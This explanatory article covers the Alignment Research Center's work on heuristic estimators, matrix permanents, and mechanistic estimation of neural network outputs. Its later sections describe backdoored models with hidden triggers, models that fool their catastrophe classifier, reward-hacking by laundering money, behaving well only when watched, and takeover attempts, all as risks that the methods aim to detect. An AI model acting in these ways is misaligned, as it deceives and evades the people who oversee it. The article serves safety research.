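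### Merging by sampling

Since the exact merge is so hard, Christiano and colleagues also tried an approximate one. They call $f$ approximately $X$-accurate if the best multiple of $X$ to add to it is small compared with $f$ itself:

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[(Y-f)X]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}[X^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f^2].$$

They also require approximate self-accuracy, because otherwise an estimator could pass by being so noisy that $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ is huge.

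The researchers' algorithm approximates the weights by sampling pairings. It draws a random pairing from one predictor and checks whether the other contains it. With enough draws, this gives a good estimate of the overlap, which the algorithm uses in the regression. Drawing random matrices from $D$ and measuring how the predictors vary together can take an exponential number of draws. For a single pairing of 40 variables, the squared product averages 1 but has a variance of about 3.5 billion.

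The number of draws that is enough depends on how similar the predictors are. Regression weights the predictors using the differences between them, so if they nearly coincide, a tiny error in the overlap can change the weights a great deal. For two predictors with correlation $\rho$, the bound on the number of draws grows as $1/(1-\rho)^4$. If each has $N$ pairings and they share all but one, then $1-\rho = 1/N$ and the bound grows as $N^4$, where $N$ can itself be exponential in the number of variables.

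In that example, $G$ could drop one of the predictors, because either alone is already self-accurate and almost perfectly accurate with respect to the other. With many predictors, though, some combination of them may nearly cancel out, and then it is not obvious which to drop. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, would avoid the dependence on similarity. Christiano and colleagues believe it would give an estimator approximately accurate with respect to each predictor in polynomial time, but not necessarily a self-accurate one. The Alignment Research Center wrote that it did not know how to do the approximate merge in general but was not confident that it was impossible. No later solution or impossibility proof seems to have appeared.

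The #P-hardness proof is weak evidence against an approximate merge. For a formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses, the first predictor has at most $2^{50}$ pairings and the second has $7^{200}$, so at most about one in $10^{154}$ of the second predictor's pairings can also belong to the first. Counting the shared pairings exactly may be infeasible, but adding the two predictors as if they shared none gives an estimate that easily meets the approximate conditions.

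### Permanents of matrices

In the second test case, matrix permanents, the regression weights are easy to compute, but the estimates they produce are problematic. The permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix $A$ is the sum of all products of $n$ entries with one from each row and one from each column. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, it is $ad + bc$, while the determinant is $ad - bc$. The determinant is easy to compute for large matrices, but the permanent is #P-hard to compute even if every entry is 0 or 1.

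Christiano and colleagues derive three estimates by presuming independence. The row-sum estimate takes one random entry from each row and ignores the rule that the columns must differ. The column-sum estimate does the reverse, and the matrix-sum estimate ignores both rules. If $r_i$ are the row sums, $c_j$ the column sums and $t$ the sum of all entries, then

$$E_{\text{row}} = \frac{n!}{n^n}\prod_i r_i, \qquad E_{\text{col}} = \frac{n!}{n^n}\prod_j c_j, \qquad E_{\text{ms}} = \frac{n!}{n^{2n}}\,t^{\,n}.$$

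The row-sum estimate is also the average permanent of all the matrices that result from shuffling the entries within each row.

Regression over matrices with independent standard normal entries can combine the three estimates. For 3 × 3 matrices, the formula in the paper gives the row-sum and column-sum estimates a weight of 41/47 each and the matrix-sum estimate a weight of −14/47. The last weight is negative because the other two estimates both already reflect the overall size of the entries. The following figures are an illustration calculated from these weights and do not come from the paper.

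| 3 × 3 matrix | Permanent | Row | Column | Matrix | Regression | Row × column / matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single 1, zeros elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0082 | −0.0025 | 0 |
| All ones | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8.7 | 6 |
| Ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere | 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The first matrix has no negative entries, so its permanent cannot be negative, but the regression estimate is negative. On the second, all three estimates are exactly right, but regression combines them into an estimate of 8.7. Regression does slightly better than the alternative on the third. It minimises the average error over $D$, where only one 3 × 3 matrix in 512 has no negative entries, so errors on such matrices have little effect on that average.

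The Alignment Research Center can accept a single unreasonable estimate, but it wants a way to correct the estimate once someone notices the problem. Respect for proofs also requires this, since it is easy to prove that a matrix without negative entries has a non-negative permanent. One could return a fixed constant for all such matrices and adjust the weights elsewhere to keep the estimator accurate, but that would discard all three estimates where they are most useful.

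The last column of the table shows the merge that Christiano and colleagues find natural for matrices without negative entries, $E_{\text{row}}E_{\text{col}}/E_{\text{ms}}$. Suppose every entry is 0 or 1, and we pick $n$ cells at random. The matrix-sum estimate reflects how often all the cells contain a 1. When they do, the cells are sometimes in $n$ different rows and sometimes in $n$ different columns. Assuming these two events are independent gives the formula. The merged estimate is never negative if the matrix has no negative entries.

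Yet this merge isn't accurate. Over the sixteen 2 × 2 matrices of zeros and ones, the permanents add up to 8, but the merged estimates add up to only about 6.56, counting the undefined estimate for the all-zero matrix as 0. Adding about 0.09 to every estimate would make the merge 1-accurate, but then a matrix with a row of zeros would get an estimate of 0.09 when its permanent is obviously 0. The problem is worse with normally distributed entries, because the sum in the denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero and the ratio has no finite average. Christiano and colleagues tried a variant that never picks the same cell twice, which came closer to self-accuracy on matrices of zeros and ones but didn't reach it.

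Accuracy depends on what one could add to an estimate to improve it, but the natural merge corrects an estimate by multiplying it. This mismatch is a more serious objection than the #P-hardness of the first test case, because faster computation would not remove it.

### The VP versus VNP proofs

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 about the permanent, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 3 December. The theorem covers only algebraic circuits, which start from the matrix entries and constants and can only add and multiply, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). This is narrower than the Quanta article's description of the result, which is that nobody can compute the permanent in polynomial time. Anthropic's proof shows that an algebraic circuit needs at least $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$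 operations for an $n \times n$ matrix, which is more than any polynomial. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both lower bounds are still far below the number of operations the best known method takes, which is about $2^n$ according to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

An ordinary program can also inspect the digits of the entries and choose its next step based on them. It is still unknown whether such a program could compute permanents, or solve #P-hard problems in general, in polynomial time.

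For the two test cases, the theorem implies that no estimator made from polynomially many additions and multiplications can always equal the permanent or the hafnian, which includes the permanent as a special case. But an estimator can be accurate in the technical sense and still be wrong on most matrices, so the theorem does not prove or disprove the conjectures about accurate merges.

It does not rule out good approximations either. The Alignment Research Center wrote that permanents cannot even be approximated efficiently, which is too broad. Approximation is known to be hard for some matrices with negative entries, but Harviainen and Koivisto note in *A Faster Practical Approximation Scheme for the Permanent* that random sampling gives polynomial-time approximation schemes for matrices without them. The known guarantees without randomness are much weaker. *A Tight Analysis of Bethe Approximation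 for Permanent* (2025) proves an approximation factor of $\sqrt{2}^{\,n}$. So computing an exact value can be #P-hard while a good approximation is feasible, which is another reason not to treat the hardness of the exact hafnian merge as decisive.

### The choice of distribution

Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy cannot replace iterated estimation and error orthogonality. Besides the two test cases, they cited the seemingly arbitrary choice of $D$, which they considered perhaps accuracy's greatest limitation. Suppose someone must guess the permanent of a 3 × 3 matrix without looking at the entries. If the entries are standard normal draws, the only 1-accurate constant is 0. If they are zeros and ones from fair coin flips, it is ¾. The all-ones matrix could come from the second distribution or from many others, and nothing about the matrix determines which average to use. It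 is just as unclear what distribution the number of twin primes below some bound would come from.

Requiring accuracy over every distribution would not help, because a distribution can consist of a single expression, and then even 1-accuracy requires the exact value. How demanding the condition is depends on $D$, but $G$ is supposed to produce its estimate from the arguments alone. Christiano and colleagues accept that a background distribution may be a useful "crutch", but they want a rule that doesn't need one. They still think a good estimator should satisfy some formal version of the principle of unpredictable errors, though they had no satisfactory version to propose.

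## Use on neural networks and ARC's later work

Christiano and colleagues wanted a heuristic estimator mainly for neural networks, because the existing ways of checking a network's behaviour are incomplete. The usual check is to run the network on many inputs and look at the outputs. A harmful behaviour with probability $p$ takes on the order of $1/p$ runs to show up, so a one-in-a-billion failure takes about a billion runs. Outputs also reveal some properties only partly. For example, testers can check whether a language model tells the truth only as far as they can tell true answers from false ones.

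Interpretability researchers look inside a network for representations of concepts, but this can only succeed where people can understand what they find. Proofs don't have this limit, but so far researchers have produced them only for small cases, such as robustness guarantees for networks with one hidden layer and accuracy bounds for small transformers, the type of network behind language models. A heuristic argument could be much shorter than a proof, and a program could use it even if no person could follow all of it.

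### Low probability estimation

Suppose a network $M$ receives inputs $x$ from a distribution $D$, and a second network $C$ reads $M$'s output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The probability of catastrophe is then the average of $C(M(x))$. Someone first finds a set of arguments $\Pi$ that explains how $M$ and $C$ work, and the estimator uses it to compute

$$G\big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[C(M(x))] \,\big|\, \Pi\big).$$

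Eric Neyman, Victor Lecomte and colleagues give a simple example in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025). Suppose $\Pi$ shows that $C$ returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, and that the three are independent on $D$. If each holds for one input in a million, the probability of catastrophe is $(10^{-6})^3 = 10^{-18}$. Observing a catastrophe by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take only about three million.

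The answer depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If a hidden trigger, present in one input in a million, made all three conditions hold, the true probability would be $10^{-6}$, a trillion times higher. An estimator that presumes independence would miss this if $\Pi$ left out the trigger.

Given the same arguments and a record of $M$'s internal computation on a single input $x^*$, $G$ could estimate how likely $C$ is to flag the output. This would be useful if $C$ is too slow to run every time.

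Rare failures matter because they may not stay rare. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A developer with a good estimate of the probability of catastrophe could search for the inputs where it is highest and train the model to lower it. Neyman and colleagues see two main obstacles to this plan. A model smarter than $C$ could learn to fool it, and sampling is too slow to supply the estimates. Most of ARC's recent work is on the second obstacle.

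### Good results for the wrong reasons

In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano (2022) imagines a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. The cameras will show a diamond if it is safe or if someone tampers with them, so the predicted images alone don't distinguish the two cases.

Mechanistic anomaly detection would look at why the model gets a good result. Let $L(x, M(x))$ be the model's loss, a score that is low when the output looks good. The first step is to find arguments $\Pi$ that make $G$'s estimate of the average loss on $D$ low. Without arguments, $G$ should expect $M$ to do as badly as a random network, so a low estimate means that $\Pi$ accounts for its success. Now take a new input $x^*$ on which the actual loss is low, and compute

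$$G\big(L(x^*, M(x^*)) \,\big|\, \Pi\big).$$

If this is also low, the usual reasons explain the good result. If it is high, $M$ did well for some other reason, and the method flags $x^*$. For a financial assistant, $\Pi$ might describe how the model chooses sound investments. If the model scored well by laundering money in a way the loss function doesn't penalize, $\Pi$ would not predict the good score.

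A flag would not prove wrongdoing, since a model can also find a new and legitimate way to succeed. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it is mostly on hold.

Safe distillation concerns two networks that do the same task, a slow one, $s$, that people trust, and a fast one, $f$, that they don't. On $D$ their outputs are similar. Here $\Pi$ has to explain the similarity, which means making $G$'s estimate of the average squared difference between $f(x)$ and $s(x)$ low. For an unfamiliar input $x^*$, one runs only $f$, records its computation, and asks for

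$$G\big(s(x^*) \,\big|\, \Pi,\ \text{computation of } f \text{ on } x^*\big).$$

The estimate will be close to $f(x^*)$ if the reason for the agreement still applies, but it may be quite different if not. A large gap would therefore be a reason not to rely on $f$.

### Finding the arguments

These are sketches of what one could do with $\Pi$. Christiano and colleagues call finding it one of the most important and difficult questions about the approach. They hoped that gradient descent, which trains networks by many small adjustments, could build up $\Pi$ while it trains $M$. But gradient descent needs a score to optimize, and they had no agreed measure of how good an explanation is.

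A bad measure could give high scores to arguments that a person or search process has cherry-picked to push the estimate up or down, like the nine large digits in the square-root example. For a network, such arguments might explain only the reassuring parts of the computation, making the estimated risk too low. One can require $G$ to detect the cherry-picking, or accept that it will skew $G$'s estimate and try to supply better arguments.

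Surprise accounting, which Hilton proposed in 2024, takes the second approach. It penalizes an argument for every computation it contains, so a short argument that explains a pattern scores better than a long list of worked-out cases. Nine separate calculations for nine hand-picked digits would incur nine penalties. Christiano and colleagues say this would help a search find good arguments but would not stop cherry-picked ones from fooling $G$.

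By the time the paper came out in October 2024, they had become interested in a more concrete kind of argument: a statistical model of the network's activations, the numbers that its neurons pass on. For example, one could fit a normal distribution to each layer's activations and use it to predict the output. Such a model is too simple to explain most behaviour, so they wanted a much richer family of models. They also wanted a score that rewards a model for agreement between neighbouring layers and for explaining the behaviour well, but they did not yet have either the family or the score.

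### Competing with sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a clearer target. Its researchers would try to estimate a network's average output mechanistically, by reasoning from its weights, and to do so at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

Neyman and colleagues illustrate the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with a network that has $2^n$ possible inputs. A simple argument suggests that its average output is 0, but it returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should return only $100/2^n$, because it has no argument that connects the other inputs to those 100. If the network does always return 1, there should be a short explanation, which the estimator must be given before it can estimate 1. Refusing to extrapolate from the sample makes sense for a deceptive model, whose behaviour on the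 tested inputs is a poor guide to the rest, though it seems perverse for an ordinary function.

Their "matching sampling principle" conjectures that this is always possible. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be a network with parameters $\theta$ and two inputs, a context $c$ and a random input $x$. For every $\theta$ there should be an explanation $\pi$, at most about as long as $\theta$, with which the estimator satisfies

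$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

in the time that $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network take, up to a constant factor. The right-hand side is the average squared error of sampling with that many runs. The context is there to prevent a trick. If there were only one quantity to estimate, $\pi$ could simply state the answer, but it is too short to list the answers for every $c$. Ordinary sampling meets the conditions on error and time, so only the word "mechanistic" excludes it, and ARC has no formal definition of that word.

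This brings back a form of accuracy, since it judges estimates by their true errors, averaged over a distribution. The connection is quite close. Write $Y$ for the true average given $c$, $f$ for the estimate, and $V$ for the average variance on the right-hand side. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, every predictor $X$ that depends on $c$ then satisfies

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[(Y-f)X]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}[X^2]\,V.$$

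This is the 2024 paper's condition for approximate accuracy, with $V$ in place of $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$. The choice of distribution is also less arbitrary than it was for matrices or twin primes. In the version of the principle for trained networks, the average is over the random choices made in training as well as over contexts, and the training procedure determines how likely each network is.

But $V$ can be much larger than $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$, particularly for rare events. If a catastrophe has probability $10^{-6}$ in every context, $V$ is about $10^{-6}$. With a budget of 10,000 runs, the permitted squared error is $10^{-10}$, while an estimate of zero has a squared error of $10^{-12}$. An estimator could therefore match sampling and still estimate the risk as zero. Neyman and colleagues expect a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling everywhere to do far better on networks with a lot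 of structure, but the principle doesn't guarantee this.

### Wide random networks

The best-developed result is for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a particular multilayer perceptron (MLP) when its inputs are drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each neuron in an MLP applies a fixed function to a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs.

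In the first layer, this needs no samples. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights 3 and 4. Their weighted sum is normal with standard deviation $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so the neuron's average output is exactly $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 1.99. From the second layer on, a neuron's inputs are neither normal nor independent, so the calculation needs more information about them.

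The algorithm, cumulant propagation, carries this information from layer to layer as a list of cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones describe departures from a normal distribution. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order $K$ in a network with $n$ neurons per layer, its squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$. Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced the general method in 2022, but the errors of a straightforward version don't shrink with width. Wu and colleagues fixed this with two corrections, including one for cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once.

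They prove that for polynomial activation functions, a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error $\varepsilon$, the best version takes on the order of $n/\varepsilon^2$ steps, while sampling takes $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. In experiments on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. According to ARC's summary, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised them for hardware.

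The rare-event test is closer to the original purpose. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a neuron near the end of the network exceeds a high threshold. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would need, the algorithm had a typical relative error below 30% even for probabilities around two in a million. With the same computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities much below two in ten thousand. On these networks, the method is therefore much more accurate than sampling for rare events, where matching sampling would not be enough.

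The researchers also used the estimates to train a network with 8 neurons per layer to imitate a random one with 16. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The Alignment Project, the fund that Lincoln advises, helped pay for the research, but Lincoln is not an author.

To see whether others can improve on these algorithms, ARC opened a public contest in June 2026 with at least $100,000 in prizes, according to Hilton, Christiano and Wu's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

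### A return to permanents

Hilton, Robinson and six others, not including Lincoln, wrote *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026), which returns to one of the test cases from the 2024 paper. They estimate averages over $x$ of products $F(c_1,x)\cdots F(c_k,x)$, where the $c_i$ are random and known. If $c_i$ is the $i$-th row of an $n \times n$ matrix, $x$ randomly assigns a different column to each row, and $F$ picks out the entry of $c_i$ in its assigned column, the average is the permanent divided by $n!$. Other choices of $F$ give the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula, or the chance that a random point lies on the correct side of all $k$ random planes.

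The method multiplies in one factor at a time. The exact product soon becomes too complicated to store, so after each step the algorithm replaces it with a simpler function. It uses the known distribution of the remaining factors to keep the parts that are likely to matter most once those factors are multiplied in.

Hilton and colleagues report that this roughly matches or beats sampling for the planes and for 3-SAT, up to logarithmic factors. They are further from matching sampling for permanents of random matrices of zeros and ones.

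In 2025 ARC listed permanents of random matrices of 1s and −1s among the problems it had solved, but Hilton and colleagues now call that case trivial. The $n!$ products in such a permanent are uncorrelated, so they nearly cancel. For a 10 × 10 matrix, estimating the average product as zero has a mean squared error of one in 3.6 million, while sampling 1,000 products has an error of about one in 1,000. An estimate of zero ignores everything about the matrix, including the row and column sums that an estimator should use according to the 2024 paper. Competing with sampling can therefore be a much weaker requirement than accuracy with respect to those predictors. Matrices of zeros and ones are harder because their products are correlated. For example, a single row of zeros makes every product zero.

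### Trained networks and ARC's critics

A random network has no learned structure to explain, so none of these algorithms needs an explanation $\pi$. Training can make a few high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that keeps only the low orders would miss them. In 2025, ARC made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. But Winer wrote in 2026 that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator needs to learn about structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

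A network's finished weights may not be enough to understand how it works. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If someone could hide a network's workings this way, studying its weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms.

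David Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, doubts that the plan can work. Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because of these doubts. The main doubt is about facts that have no explanation inside the network. For example, GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and an explanation has to accept that as given. But if an explanation can also accept as given that the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to, the explanation is useless against a model that behaves well only when someone may be checking. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts an explanation may accept as given.

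The search for explanations could also waste effort. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning that gravity connects them. An algorithm that looks for the best explanation might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory before it gets to any deception. Matolcsi also questions the belief that every surprising mathematical fact has a fairly short explanation. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the Hadamard conjecture, a simple statement about matrices of 1s and −1s, to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it.

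One ARC researcher who replied in 2025 came to agree that no realistic application could avoid the problem of unexplained facts, but still thought it would be easier to tackle once there were explanations to work with. ARC went further in a 2026 reply. It had once been prepared to accept something like the value of a chess queen as a brute fact, but now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational setting, and accepts facts as given only when they concern data from the outside world. For example, an estimator should be able to predict how much a chess program's chance of winning falls when it loses its queen, and do so more accurately than playing out a number of games would. ARC would prefer the facts it accepts about data to be simple, like "Obama follows Barack", rather than facts like "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

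On wasted effort, the reply says that ARC no longer plans to choose which behaviours to explain. A single explanation, about as large as the network, would cover all its learned structure, and the estimator would deal with unstructured details by computing for longer. Deciding which facts about the outside world to include is still a problem of the kind Matolcsi described. The new position is much easier to test than the old one but more ambitious, and ARC has not yet passed the test on a small trained network, let alone a chess program.

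Another objection would apply even if it did. A commenter on Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) argued that nothing inside a model determines whether an action served what a person wanted, because that depends on the person and the circumstances. A reply from ARC to a different question in the same discussion suggests a partial way around this, which is to use the estimator to assess how likely an investigation would be to find something badly wrong. The estimate should rise sharply when a model begins an attempt to take over, unless investigators would fail to notice the takeover.

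Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director, and describes the agenda as two bets. The first is that good explanations exist for everything a network computes, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding them is not much harder than training the network, which Christiano gives less than even odds. Christiano puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, while Matolcsi put it at about 0%. If the approach is going to fail, Christiano thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
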